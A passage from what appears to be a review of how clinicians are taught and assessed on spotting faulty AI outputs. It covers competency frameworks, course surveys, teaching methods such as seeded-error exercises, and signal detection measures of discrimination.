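The table compares three of the frameworks and the European rules on the concepts from earlier sections. It covers the student's tasks in the foundations and ethics domains of the learner matrix, the knowledge, skills and attitudes competencies in AI-PACE, and the whole list for educators. It also covers the AI Act's provisions on human oversight and on the duties of organizations that use high-risk AI.

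| Concept | AAMC's learner matrix | McGrath and colleagues | Billings and colleagues | EU AI Act (2024 text) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distribution shift | Not named | Indirectly, as whether a tool suits a patient population | Indirectly, as factors that affect accuracy | Indirectly, as unsuitable input data or unexpected performance |
| Proxy labels | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
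| Subgroup bias | Bias in general | Bias in general | Bias in data and outputs, including structural bias | Not named |
| Automation bias | As over-reliance that undermines skills | Named | Named | Named |
| Fabrication | Only as inaccuracy | Only as sources of error | Only as factors that affect accuracy | Not named |
| Reporting of failures | Not named | Not named | Not named | Serious incidents, reported by the organization |

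Automation bias gets the best coverage, probably because it applies to every kind of tool. Proxy labels are missing from all four lists, although a proxy label caused the best-known case of racial bias in a medical algorithm. A student could learn from any of these lists that algorithms can be biased and still not think to ask what a risk score was trained to predict.

The other large gap in the three educational lists is reporting. The lists concentrate on what one person does with an output, so a resident could meet every item by correcting the scribe's mistakes without ever telling anyone that it keeps making them. An item on reporting would be easy to add and simpler to assess than most of the others, because a teacher can check whether a student's report identifies the tool, the date, the output and the error.

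### Hard to assess and quick to date

Critics of competency lists have long doubted that the items correspond to anything an examiner can measure. The matrix's item on evaluating outputs is hard to measure because it combines separate judgments of accuracy, bias, completeness and relevance. A student may be good at spotting a wrong dose but bad at noticing that the note omits the patient's allergy. The item also sets no pass mark, so two examiners could watch the same student check the same note and disagree about whether the student had passed.

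A suitable standard also depends on where the clinician works. A radiologist who reads mammograms with AI needs to find cancers that the software did not mark, while a family doctor who uses an AI scribe needs to find false sentences in its notes. A single national standard has to be vague enough to cover both.

Competency lists also go out of date quickly, and the IACAI has already replaced its 2025 matrices with 2026 versions. Some of the changes had little to do with technology. In the AAMC's 2025 version, one recommendation for international bodies was to embed equity, diversity and inclusion in every policy, while the item with the same number in 2026 is about the global exchange of knowledge. Frequent revision therefore doesn't guarantee that a list keeps up with the ways AI fails.

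The frameworks already partly address these complaints. The scoping review presents its 170 objectives as an inventory for others to refine and prioritize, not a finished curriculum. The learner matrix recommends that schools develop ways to assess AI literacy and that an international group keep the standards up to date. The AAMC also proposes a clearinghouse of training materials to which educators worldwide could contribute, so that new examples could reach teachers without a new edition of the competencies.

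McGrath and colleagues similarly criticize an earlier list that experts had agreed on through a Delphi process. They argue that it defined what to teach but not how the skill should progress during training. They propose returning to AI repeatedly in existing courses, such as biostatistics and evidence-based medicine. This would let teachers update an example each year without changing the underlying lesson.

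For assessment, they point to a proposal by Gin and colleagues based on entrustable professional activities. These are tasks, such as admitting a patient, that trainees may do with less supervision once they have shown they are ready. Gin and colleagues would judge AI tools in a similar way, alongside the trainees who use them. This approach usefully ties trust to a specific task. But a vendor can replace a model overnight, much faster than a resident's ability is likely to change, and the hospital would then have to start judging the tool again.

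These replies deal with aging better than with assessment. Teachers can swap an old example for a new one, but "critically evaluate AI outputs" remains as hard to grade as before. A narrower item, such as "find the medication errors in a set of scribe drafts without altering the correct entries," would be easier to grade. It covers only one tool and one kind of mistake, so a school would need several such items. Still, an examiner could tell whether a student had passed, and the school could keep the item when the scribe's software changed and replace only the drafts.

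## What is taught now, and by which methods?

Most medical schools in the United States and Canada now teach something about AI, but the courses described in print spend little time on finding a model's errors. Several methods for teaching this skill are already in use or have been proposed, but few have been tested to see whether learners catch more errors afterwards.

### How many programs teach AI

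By the AAMC's count, 77% of US and Canadian medical schools had AI in their curricula in 2024, up from 53% a year earlier. The figure doesn't measure teaching hours, so a school with one lecture on chatbots may count the same as one with a month-long course.

Little of this teaching seems to have reached the wards. *Artificial Intelligence in the Internal Medicine Clerkship* (Kumar, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of the directors of internal medicine clerkships, where students help care for adult patients under supervision. Directors at 113 of 141 accredited US schools responded. Most (58.8%) thought it important for medical schools to include AI, but none reported any AI content in their own clerkship. Some supervisors probably discuss AI informally without the director knowing. Still, many students could hear a lecture on automation bias in their first year and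 finish this clerkship without discussing a real AI output with a supervisor.

Residency programs started later. The Alliance for Academic Internal Medicine's *2025 APDIM Annual Survey of Internal Medicine Residency Program Directors* (2026) found that 32.2% of programs offered formal instruction on appropriate uses of AI in late 2025, and another 46.7% planned to start the following academic year. If they all did, the share is now close to 80%. But the survey question listed a noon conference, typically a lunchtime talk, as an example of formal instruction, and it didn't ask about errors. The 2026 survey may have more detail, since APDIM, the program directors' association, planned a full section on AI.

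A stricter count gives a much lower figure. *AI Integration in Spanish Undergraduate Medical Education* (Enériz Janeiro, Pitombeira Pereira and colleagues, 2026) covers the published course guides of all 52 Spanish medical schools. Ten schools had a course mainly about AI, six more mentioned it in a broader course, and 36 listed nothing on AI. The courses made up an average of 1.17% of the degree, and nearly all were optional. Of the 11 courses mainly about AI or classed with them, only two clearly covered generative AI, the kind students are most likely to be using already. Course guides can omit an hour on AI inside a statistics course, so the actual amount of teaching is probably somewhat higher.

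Surveys of learners also suggest that training is rare. *Use, Concerns, and Perspectives on AI in Health Care* found that only 6.6% of 1,366 French health professionals and students had received formal AI training, while 78.3% of those who answered a separate question wanted it. In *Preparing tomorrow's physicians for AI-driven healthcare*, 108 of 154 medical students, interns and residents reported no AI training of any kind, but 94 of the 154 felt prepared to work with AI, so at least 48 felt prepared without training.

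AI training for nurses is harder to count. *Artificial Intelligence Integration in U.S. Healthcare Professional Degree Programs*, a 2026 review, describes progress as uneven across the health professions and finds more surveys and frameworks than evaluations of teaching. Neither the *Essentials* nor employers guarantee nurses a class on how AI fails.

"AI education" can also mean teaching with AI, which is a different subject. *Implementation of AI in oncology* (Tene, Vique López and colleagues, 2026) reviews 16 studies of AI in cancer education. Most concerned chatbots that answer questions about cancer, or software that labels anatomy in surgical videos. None was a course on catching AI's mistakes. A hospital could adopt all of these tools without giving its oncologists any practice at checking them.

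### What the courses contain

Few AI courses have concentrated on teaching students to judge AI. Ma, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Promoting AI Competencies for Medical Students*, found 11 published programs from 2016 to mid-2024, lasting from 16 hours to a year. Eight were electives and only one was compulsory. Three taught programming, six covered safety and ethics, and only one explicitly taught students to evaluate models critically. One program tested knowledge objectively, while five relied on students' self-ratings.

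Emory University in Atlanta ran an early and well-documented elective, which 19 students took between May 2021 and June 2022. *AI Education for Fourth-Year Medical Students* (Abid, Murugan and colleagues, 2024) describes a month of online study with weekly meetings. Students learned how developers train and evaluate neural networks, and what can go wrong when a hospital installs one. They then chose one of three projects: a review of AI in their specialty, a proposal for a new tool, or a search for sources of error and bias in three public datasets. The dataset project is the most relevant to recognizing machine learning failures. For example, a student might find that a dataset labels pneumonia differently at two hospitals, a difference that a model could learn to use as a shortcut.

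Every student passed because the faculty advisor graded effort. Students' average rating of their own understanding of AI rose from 2.5 to 4.1 out of 5, though 15 answered before the course and only 12 after. Their ratings of their own data science skills fell from 2.6 to 1.9, a change that could be due to chance. Abid and colleagues suggest that students had been overconfident and discovered how hard the work was. If so, a useful course can lower self-ratings, and neither a rise nor a fall is a good measure of success. The researchers also call self-reported confidence a flawed measure and ask for an objective test.

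*Prompt, but Verify*, the Harvard Macy Institute course mentioned earlier, covers language models in five self-paced online modules. Daniel Novak of the University of California, Riverside, designed it around having trainees use a chatbot to write educational material for patients. Trainees trace each claim to a source, then judge that source as they would any other research, asking how many patients a study included and whether it had a control group. This catches cases where a chatbot cites a real but tiny study as though it settled the question, which a search for fake citations would miss.

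Residents need training closer to their daily work. Hofstra's *Bridging the Gap* (2025) proposes teaching internal medicine residents AI concepts, digital health tools and the critical reading of AI studies. It predicts that participants' understanding will improve by at least 50%. However, a resident could meet that target without getting better at finding a false sentence in a note.

### Who can teach it

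The shortage of qualified teachers may explain much of this. In Kumar and colleagues' survey, 84.2% of directors named their faculty's knowledge of AI as a barrier, and 75.4% named their own. Older doctors can usually teach students to read an X-ray because they have read thousands, but few have years of experience with AI scribes, and some are using them for the first time at the same time as their students.

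AI specialists may lack the clinical knowledge to recognize some failures. Most of the programs in Ma and colleagues' review drew their instructors from university faculties and AI researchers, and only one paired an informatics teacher with several clinicians. A computer scientist can explain why a model overfits (learns quirks of its training data that don't hold elsewhere) but might not notice that a draft note has omitted a dangerous symptom.

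The gap remained in October 2026, when *Study finds AI literacy gaps among ID faculty, fellows* (Anderson, 2026) reported that infectious disease faculty had limited confidence in using AI responsibly. Professional bodies have begun to train teachers. For example, *From Insight to Impact* (2026), an Academic Internal Medicine Week course in Seattle, was meant to prepare residency faculty to lead on AI in their institutions. One course will not produce many experts, so it matters how much AI expertise each teaching method requires.

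### Appraising a validation study

Medical students already learn to critique drug trials, and the same approach suits studies that test a model on new patients. A teacher could use the first Epic sepsis model as an example. The class would use the company's own accuracy figures to decide whether to buy the tool. It would then read the Michigan study and work out who the patients were, how each team defined sepsis, and whether the researchers counted scores from before or after a doctor had acted.

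The most useful step is to apply the results to the learners' own ward. Suppose 2% of patients there have sepsis. If the model detects 33% of them and raises false alerts for about 17% of the others, as in Michigan, about one in 26 of its alerts will be correct. Learners can do this calculation with a calculator to estimate how much work the tool will create.

Students can study known failures in a similar way if the teacher withholds the cause at first. With the care-management score, the teacher might show the inputs and the good accuracy figures, ask which patients the score would overlook, and only then reveal that it predicted cost. Because students may memorize this famous example, the teacher should follow it with a new one, such as an invented model that predicts readmission from a hospital's own records. A student who understands proxy labels will ask about patients who went to a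 different hospital, since the model counts them as having stayed well.

Both exercises prepare clinicians to question a vendor or serve on a purchasing committee, but they don't help a nurse identify which alerts are false during a shift. They also require a teacher who is comfortable with statistics.

### An unaided first read

Learners practice an unaided first read by writing down a diagnosis, their confidence in it and the finding that would change their mind before opening the AI output. Because the answer is written down, they can't claim afterwards to have agreed with the AI all along. Over 20 cases, a teacher can count how often the learner abandoned a right answer for a wrong one, and how often the AI corrected a mistake. A learner who rarely abandons right answers but ignores most corrections needs different advice from one who copies every output.

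The method also protects the knowledge that checking depends on. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025), a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, distinguishes "deskilling," the loss of a skill, from "never-skilling," the failure to acquire it, and "mis-skilling," in which AI errors teach the learner to do something wrong. In an earlier survey by Marchi and Corbetta of 118 lung specialists in ten countries, 73% were concerned about losing procedural skills and 83% about trainees failing to develop them. Their *Artificial Intelligence-Related Risks in Interventional Pulmonology* (2026) discusses these results and cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors found fewer precancerous growths without AI after a period of working with it.

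Rehman's letter *Ambient AI in Residency Training* (October 2026) applies the idea to AI scribes. Residents would first show that they can write a good note alone, then use a scribe under supervision, and finally use it routinely. Rehman points out that checking and editing a draft are separate skills, which existing standards for accurate documentation don't cover. The proposal's drawback is that residents waiting for access would lose the time a scribe saves, which was more than two hours of documentation a week in the study Rehman was responding to.

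Being able to write a good note unaided may also not be enough, since some of the Yale students replaced their own fuller opening line with the scribe's poorer one. Rehman's second stage, supervised use, therefore needs its own exercises in comparing a draft with what happened in the encounter.

### Talking through disagreements

Some teaching can happen when a learner and an AI tool disagree about a patient. Heslin (2026), an emergency physician at Stony Brook University, gives an invented example in *When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict*. A student examines a 52-year-old woman with sharp chest pain that changes with position and worsens when her chest is pressed. Her ECG is normal, so the student wants to send her home, but a risk tool labels her "intermediate" and recommends admission. Heslin warns that supervisors may defer to the tool, dismiss it, or avoid the subject, and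 that each response teaches the student something unhelpful.

Her alternative, SEED, has four stages: Surface, Explore, Evaluate and Decide. The supervisor first has the student state both recommendations aloud. They then explore which facts each one rests on. In this case, the tool may have given great weight to the words "chest pain" and none to the effect of pressing on the chest. To evaluate the disagreement, they ask what information the tool could not have had, what would change the student's mind, and what would happen to the patient if either side were wrong. Finally, the clinician decides, records the reasons and arranges follow-up. A short version takes two or three minutes, which is realistic in a busy emergency department.

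SEED requires little technical knowledge and works with any tool, but Heslin has proposed it without testing it. It begins only when somebody notices a disagreement. The resident who signed the apixaban note never disagreed with the draft, so SEED would not have started. Supervisors could cover this gap by choosing a few cases each week in which the learner accepted the output and asking how the learner checked it.

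The discussion can also end before anyone knows who was right. A student who confidently overrules the tool and never learns the patient's outcome may become more confident without becoming more accurate. A supervisor can keep a list of disagreements and look up the outcomes two weeks later. Heslin also suggests asking the AI why its answer differs. This could reveal an incorrect blood pressure reading if the tool is a risk score that displays its inputs, but a chatbot's explanation is much less reliable.

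Abdulnour and colleagues similarly want supervisors to teach, assess and demonstrate critical thinking whenever learners use AI. Their approach, DEFT-AI, takes the supervisor through diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation about the learner's future use of AI. Unlike SEED, it can start whenever a learner has used a chatbot, whether or not the learner disagreed with it. This is useful because learners often don't object when the AI is wrong. The review cites a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from a language model.

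### Trying to make a model fail

Trainees can also look for errors deliberately. In an exercise Novak calls the "majority report," they put the same question to several AI systems, then change a detail such as the patient's race, age or sex. If the recommendation changes in a way the medical evidence doesn't justify, they have found a possible bias.

Chatbots vary their answers to the same question, so a learner who asks once about a man and once about a woman may mistake chance for bias. Asking each version ten times and counting the recommendations is safer. Some differences are also correct, such as a lower dose for an older patient. Agreement among several systems is only weak evidence that an answer is right, since their developers may have trained them on much of the same text.

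In a simple variation based on the invented-detail problem, each learner adds a made-up blood test to a fictional case, asks the model they use for an interpretation ten times, and then repeats the exercise with a warning that some details may be false. Learners see how convincing the invented explanation sounds and how much the warning helps. Because they added the false detail themselves, they don't practice the harder task of noticing one that a colleague copied into the chart.

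### Which methods have evidence

| Method | Failures it suits best | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appraising validation studies | Distribution shift, proxy labels, poor calibration | In use, as part of wider courses |
| Studying known failures | Proxy labels, shortcuts, group differences | In use; Emory measured only self-ratings |
| Unaided first read | Wrong diagnoses and image readings | Tested as a way of working, with mixed results; Rehman's stages for scribes are a proposal |
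| Reviewing disagreements | Wrong outputs that the learner already doubts | SEED and DEFT-AI are proposals |
| Trying to make a model fail | Fabrication, false details, bias | In use in Novak's course |
| Seeded errors with debriefing | False or missing statements, missed findings | Tested mainly with automation outside medicine |

A method can be "in use" whether or not it works. The section "Does training change how clinicians respond to faulty outputs?" covers the trials that measured those responses after training.

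Practice with seeded errors has the clearest rationale of the six methods, because learners practice the task they will have to do at work and then find out whether they were right. Doctors rarely get that feedback in ordinary work, where they may never learn that something they signed contained a false sentence.

### A 60-minute session with seeded errors

The following session is an untested illustration. It suits about 12 residents or senior students and needs one clinician to run it and a second person to help with the discussion. It uses scribe notes because a clinician can write the material without knowing how to build a model.

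The teacher writes eight invented visits, each with a transcript of about 250 words, and has the hospital's own scribe draft a note from each if the hospital's rules allow. A colleague checks the drafts and corrects any real errors. This check is essential because a learner might otherwise lose a point for finding a genuine mistake. The teacher then edits each draft into ten short numbered statements and plants the errors below, matching the scribe's style.

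| Visit | What the transcript contains | What the draft contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1. Knee pain | A routine visit | A correct note |
| A2. Blood pressure | The patient stopped lisinopril because of a cough | "Continues lisinopril 10 mg daily" |
| A3. Diabetes | The patient takes 110 units of insulin a day | The same dose, correctly |
| A4. Headache | The patient lost vision in one eye for ten minutes | No mention of vision |
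| B1. Cough, by telephone | Nobody examined the patient | "Lungs clear" |
| B2. Back pain | A routine visit | A correct note |
| B3. Child's earache | The mother describes a rash after amoxicillin | No mention of the rash |
| B4. Thyroid check | The patient takes levothyroxine at bedtime | The same timing, correctly |

In each set of four notes, one contains a false statement, one has an omission and two are correct. The insulin dose and the bedtime tablet are there to tempt suspicious readers into "correcting" something unusual but true. Half the class starts with set A and the other half with set B.

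| Minutes | Activity |
| --- | --- |
| 0–5 | The teacher explains that some drafts contain errors and others don't, without saying how many |
| 5–17 | Round one: learners read, correct and sign four notes, at three minutes each |
| 17–27 | Each half of the class discusses its own set, using an answer sheet |
| 27–32 | The teacher demonstrates a checking routine |
| 32–44 | Round two: learners use the routine on the other set |
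| 44–54 | Learners score both rounds and discuss the results together |
| 54–60 | Each learner writes a report of one error |

In round one, learners read the transcript, turn it face down and open the draft. They may look at the transcript again whenever they like, and the teacher notes who does. This imitates a clinic, where doctors remember the visit but have to make an effort to check the recording.

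The two halves hold their first discussion at separate tables so nobody hears the answers to the set they haven't read. Four questions, adapted from SEED, are enough. What did you think the patient had said before you read the draft? Where did the draft differ? What could have settled the matter? What might have happened to the patient if you had signed? The last question matters most for the headache case, because brief loss of vision can be a warning sign of permanent blindness.

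The routine takes less than a minute per note. Before opening the draft, the learner writes down any change in medicines, any allergy or drug reaction, the main symptom and how long it has lasted, what the clinician examined, and the plan. The learner then checks every drug, dose, allergy and examination finding in the draft. Finally, they check their own list for anything the draft left out.

Learners get two scores for each round, one for how many of the two errors they found and one for how many of the 39 correct statements they wrongly changed. Suppose one resident finds both errors and changes one correct statement, while another also finds both but changes 12. The second resident was more suspicious but less accurate, and in a clinic would have added errors to the record while correcting the original two. Showing the class both scores makes this obvious, which a lecture on appropriate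 reliance might not.

Because the halves swap sets, a teacher can see whether the class improved without worrying that one set was easier. Twelve learners have 24 chances to find an error in each round, which is enough for a rough impression of the group. Each learner sees only two errors per round, which is far too few to grade one person. Learners could also improve because they are more alert the second time, so an improvement wouldn't prove that the routine works.

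For the final report, each learner records the tool and its version, the date, the false or missing statement, what the patient said, and any recent changes, such as a software update. The teacher should check before the session whether the hospital has a reporting form and, if it does, bring it.

Half of these drafts contain an error, a much higher rate than a good scribe should produce. The teacher should say so at the end, because learners may otherwise expect an error in every second note and stop checking when they don't find one. Continuing with one or two drafts a week for several months, most of them correct, would prepare them better for rare errors. The drafts must stay in a training system, because a seeded error in a real patient's record could harm someone.

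Nurses can use the same timetable with eight sepsis scores in place of notes. For each patient, they read the vital signs and nursing notes, write down how worried they are, and then see the score and decide whether to call a doctor. In one case, someone has typed a heart rate of 160 instead of 60 and triggered an alert. In another, the patient is confused and breathless but the score is low because the blood count hasn't come back. The other six scores are sound, and include a correct alert for a patient who looks fairly well. Ignoring that alert and trusting the low score both count as errors.

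## How can the ability to spot a faulty output be measured?

The most direct way to measure this skill is to give clinicians a mix of right and wrong outputs, then count the wrong ones they catch and the right ones they reject. Few AI courses do this. Most ask learners whether they liked the course or feel readier to use AI, and the answers are weak evidence of whether learners can find an error.

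### What courses measure now

Reviewers often sort evaluations of medical training by the Kirkpatrick-Barr levels, which run from learners' reactions up to benefits for patients. *Assessing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence education and training for healthcare workers* (Woods, Lyons and colleagues, 2026) applied these levels to 27 studies of AI training published before late August 2024. The studies covered about 2,160 learners in ten countries, and a single study could count at several levels.

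| Level | What researchers measured | Studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Learners' reactions to the course | 19 |
| 2a | Attitudes, including confidence | 21 |
| 2b | Knowledge or skills, by a test | 6 |
| 3 | Behavior at work | 2 |
| 4a | Changes in an organization's practice | 0 |
| 4b | Benefits to patients | 0 |

Even the two studies at level 3 had little to do with errors. They reported that learners went on to do AI research, start workplace projects, or seek internships and PhD places, all of which a doctor could do without reading a draft note any more carefully.

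Evaluation has become more common. In an earlier review, *Artificial Intelligence Education Programs for Health Care Professionals*, only 5 of 41 papers reported any results from evaluating the training. But *AI literacy in undergraduate medical education*, a July 2026 review, still found that publications more often define AI literacy or map it to competencies than assess it as something students do.

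Convenience probably explains much of this. Tsuei (2026), in *AI Competency*, discusses the worry that examiners will assess something easier when a competency is hard to measure. The questionnaires in *Effect of a flipped classroom course to foster medical students' AI literacy* took students less than ten minutes each and did not require anyone to write a faulty scribe note.

### Satisfaction and self-rated readiness

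Satisfaction surveys help a school fix a boring or badly timed course, but they don't measure learning. People who drop out also rarely fill them in. In one 12-week online course that Woods and colleagues reviewed, only 28 of 93 learners finished.

A common way for learners to rate their own ability is the Medical Artificial Intelligence Readiness Scale for Medical Students (MAIRS-MS). Karaca, Çalışkan and Demir (2021) developed it with nearly 900 students at two Turkish universities and described it in *Medical artificial intelligence readiness scale for medical students (MAIRS-MS)*. Students rate 22 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), so totals run from 22 to 110. Eight statements cover knowledge of AI and data, eight cover using AI, three cover its strengths, limits and prospects, and three cover ethics. A typical statement is "I can explain the limitations of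 AI technology."

The scale is reliable in that students who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others (Cronbach's alpha 0.88, where 1 is the maximum). This suggests that the statements measure something in common, but not that they measure skill, since none comes with an AI output to judge. The resident who signed the false apixaban note could honestly have agreed with nearly all the statements.

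A school can use the scale, as its developers intended, to learn where students feel unprepared. The total scores are harder to interpret. Gastroenterologists in China had a median of 82, according to *Artificial intelligence literacy and associated factors among gastroenterologists in China*, but nobody has validated a cutoff for adequate readiness. *Translation and psychometric validation of the Medical Artificial Intelligence Readiness Scale*, which tested a Chinese version, warns against treating scores as "definitive indicators of competence."

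Researchers don't always heed such warnings. *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking* labels an adapted version of the scale a measure of competence, although the scale asked students about their perceived ability. In *Adoption of artificial intelligence tools among pharmacy students in Syria*, Alajlani, Alnokkari and Aljerf (2026) concluded that students had deficient verification skills, but their survey asked 295 students to rate how well they could identify erroneous outputs and judge credibility. The low ratings might reflect poor skills or modesty, and researchers would need a test to distinguish the two.

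People's ratings of their own AI literacy barely predict their test scores. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies that compared self-rated AI literacy with scores on an objective test, and found a correlation of 0.055, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The exact figure is uncertain because all three studies came from one research program and the largest has an unexplained statistical discrepancy. But *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also found low correlations among 288 Taiwanese teachers, some of whom overestimated themselves while others underestimated themselves. None of these studies focused on clinicians. Still, anyone who wants to use clinicians' self-ratings instead of a test should first show that they predict test scores better than the self-ratings in these studies did.

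Self-ratings also tend to rise after a course. In *Integrating Generative AI Into Clinical Reasoning Education for Medical Students*, the average self-rating of 139 students rose from 3.57 to 4.23, a large effect by the usual standards. As with the Emory elective, the rise doesn't show whether the students became better at catching errors.

Asking about distrust doesn't solve the problem. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* tested a questionnaire on 146 people who had initially disagreed with an AI's advice on how urgently to seek care. Following the advice correlated at 0.35 with trust scores but only −0.19 with distrust scores. A course that raises distrust scores may therefore barely change behavior.

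### Knowledge tests

Knowledge tests have right answers, so learners can't score well through confidence alone. The generative AI test in *GLAT* (2024) has 20 multiple-choice questions. Its scores predicted how well students performed on tasks with a chatbot, while students' self-rated ChatGPT proficiency did not. This is a good reason to prefer a test to a questionnaire, although working well with a chatbot is a broader skill than catching its mistakes.

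Such tests are still uncommon. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* found 76 studies that measured AI knowledge, mostly among physicians and trainees, and 66 of those studies relied on self-ratings. Lintner (2024), in *A systematic review of AI literacy scales*, found 13 self-report scales and three that he classed as performance-based. Those three consist almost entirely of multiple-choice or true-false questions, so they test knowledge about AI rather than what people do with a faulty output.

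The resident with the apixaban note would probably have passed such a test. When a student who scores well misses an error, the score only rules out ignorance of the concept as the reason. A student who scores poorly may still be able to catch errors. An experienced nurse, for example, might recognize a nonsensical sepsis score without knowing what a label is.

### Performance on right and wrong outputs

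In a performance test, learners judge actual outputs, with errors that are either planted or the model's own. Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, used a model's own errors. In a revision lecture at Imperial College London, they showed 148 final-year students GPT-3.5's answers to ten multiple-choice exam questions, five of which it had got wrong. For each answer, students said whether it was correct and what information they had needed to decide.

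On the median question, 61% of students judged the answer correctly, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The figure fell to 56% after the researchers excluded students who gave vague or inaccurate reasons. This is the result for a typical question, so it doesn't show that 56% of students had the necessary knowledge, as Waldock and colleagues later claim. The same figure could come from 148 students of similar ability or from a mixture of excellent and very weak ones.

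On average across individual questions, 71% of students recognized a wrong answer as wrong, but only 57% recognized a right answer as right, so students often rejected good advice.

The comparison is rough. The share of students responding fell from 98% on the first question to 59% on the last, and those who kept responding may have differed from those who stopped. The two questions with the most responses also both had wrong answers. The students were eight weeks from their final exams and might have done better after more revision.

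Waldock and colleagues also asked students which teaching had helped. Of the comments on this, 72% named pathology or interactive case-based sessions. That fits the view that clinicians need medical knowledge to catch AI's mistakes, but the students were rating their own teaching. Nobody compared students who had received this teaching with students who hadn't.

Another approach is to measure what learners decide, without asking them whether the AI is right. In *Using Clinical Simulation to Evaluate AI-Enabled Decision Support*, Lyell, Lustig and colleagues had 34 Australian medical students diagnose nine patients from a short description and a chest X-ray. Each student saw three cases with correct advice, three with incorrect advice and three with none. The researchers wrote correct and incorrect advice for every case and assigned it at random, so that hard cases would not be concentrated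 in one condition.

Students reached the right diagnosis in 81% of cases with correct advice, 60% with no advice and 49% with incorrect advice. The no-advice figure is essential for measuring the harm done by incorrect advice. Students got 51% of cases wrong with incorrect advice, but they would have got about 40% wrong with no advice.

Medical schools could test this ability in practical exams. *A Chinese Expert Consensus on the Artificial Intelligence Proficiency of Medical Students* proposes exam stations in which an AI misdiagnosis has led to a dispute with a patient, or an AI-written note conflicts with the clinical facts. Its scoring scale gives 20 points for verifying data, 30 for ethical judgment and 50 for communicating with the patient. A student could lose every point for verification and still score 80 out of 100, so a school that wants to know who can find errors needs to report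 the verification score separately.

### Behavior at work

Behavior at work is in principle the strongest measure, because a clinician who catches errors during a quiet test may miss them at the end of a shift. Many hospitals could count how often nurses dismiss alerts or how heavily doctors edit drafts from AI scribes. But behavior at work is also the easiest measure to misread. If nurses dismiss more alerts after a course, for example, they may be dismissing correct ones.

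The hospital therefore needs to know which outputs were wrong. For an AI scribe, it could take a random sample of recorded visits, with the patients' permission, and have reviewers compare each draft with the recording. They would then check whether the doctor had corrected the errors before signing and left the true statements alone. This is slow work. If one draft in a hundred contains a serious error, reviewers would have to read about 2,000 drafts to find 20 such errors. A simulation with errors planted in advance takes much less work.

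### Separating skill from suspicion

Suppose that after a course, a clinician rejects 60% of wrong outputs, up from 30%, but also rejects 20% of right outputs, up from 5%. The increase in rejections could come from better discrimination between right and wrong outputs or from a greater readiness to reject any output. Signal detection theory, a mathematical model of decisions based on uncertain evidence, can separate these two possible causes.

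*Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* uses signal detection theory to study how doctors decide which patients need a cancer referral, and the same reasoning applies to AI outputs. Each output makes the clinician suspicious to some degree. Wrong outputs cause more suspicion on average, but some right ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine, so the suspicion levels for right and wrong outputs form two overlapping bell curves. The clinician rejects any output whose suspicion level is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more wrong outputs but also rejects more right ones.

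The distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d-prime. It measures discrimination:

d-prime = z(share of wrong outputs rejected) − z(share of right outputs rejected)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, smaller shares become negative and larger ones positive. A separate measure, c, describes the threshold and equals minus half the sum of the two z-scores. A higher c means the clinician is more reluctant to reject an output.

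| | Before the course | After the course |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 30% (z = −0.52) | 60% (z = 0.25) |
| Right outputs rejected | 5% (z = −1.64) | 20% (z = −0.84) |
| d-prime | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| Threshold (c) | 1.08 | 0.29 |

The threshold has dropped sharply while d-prime has stayed near 1.1, so the clinician has become more suspicious but no better at telling wrong outputs from right ones. If the clinician had caught 60% of wrong outputs while still rejecting only 5% of right ones, d-prime would have risen to 1.90.

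If a course makes clinicians reject more outputs, both right and wrong, a school can truthfully report higher accuracy on its test even though the clinicians make more mistakes at work. On a test where half of the outputs are wrong, a clinician's accept-or-reject decisions could improve from 62.5% correct to 70%. In a clinic where 10% of outputs are wrong, the same change in behavior would lower the figure from 88.5% to 78%, because there are far more right outputs to reject.

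More suspicion can still be worthwhile. Among 1,000 outputs in that clinic, the clinician now catches 30 more errors but also rejects 135 more correct outputs, or 4.5 for each extra error caught. That is acceptable if a missed error could kill someone and a needless rejection adds a minute of checking. But a memo telling staff to be stricter might achieve as much, so a course meant to teach detection should have to raise d-prime.

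A study outside medicine shows why the distinction matters. The training in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* used 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, which could simply have taught analysts to answer "AI-generated" more often. The researchers' signal detection analysis (2026) largely ruled this out, since d-prime rose by 0.36 and the threshold did not shift significantly.

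If the Imperial students' average results are treated as one person's, d-prime is about 0.7, lower than the imaginary clinician's both before and after the course. This is only a rough estimate, because averages can hide large differences between students and between questions.

When a test contains few errors, a learner may catch all of them or none, and the z-score of 100% or 0% is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a standard correction, which adds half to each count and one to each total. In the training session, both residents found the two seeded errors, but the first changed 1 of the 39 correct statements and the second changed 12. With the correction, their d-primes are about 2.7 and 1.5. If the first resident had missed one of the errors, that resident's d-prime would have been 1.8.

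Some imaging studies calculate d-prime for a task other than spotting faulty outputs. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* uses it to measure how well people told images with cancer from images without it. D-prime was highest when the computer aid was right and lowest when the aid was wrong. This difference shows how much the aid influenced people, but it doesn't directly measure how well they could tell when the aid was wrong.

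### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs both correct and incorrect outputs, because d-prime cannot be calculated from incorrect ones alone. Some of the correct outputs should look surprising, like the unusually large insulin dose in the training session. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* points out that a test that scores only the errors caught "rewards suspicion." Ideally, every case should have a correct and an incorrect version, as in Lyell's experiment, and clinicians should be randomly assigned to see one or the other.

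Researchers also need to know what participants would have decided alone. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had people classify images without advice, then classify the same images with advice in a later session. Comparing the two sessions separates people who followed bad advice from people who would have made the mistake anyway.

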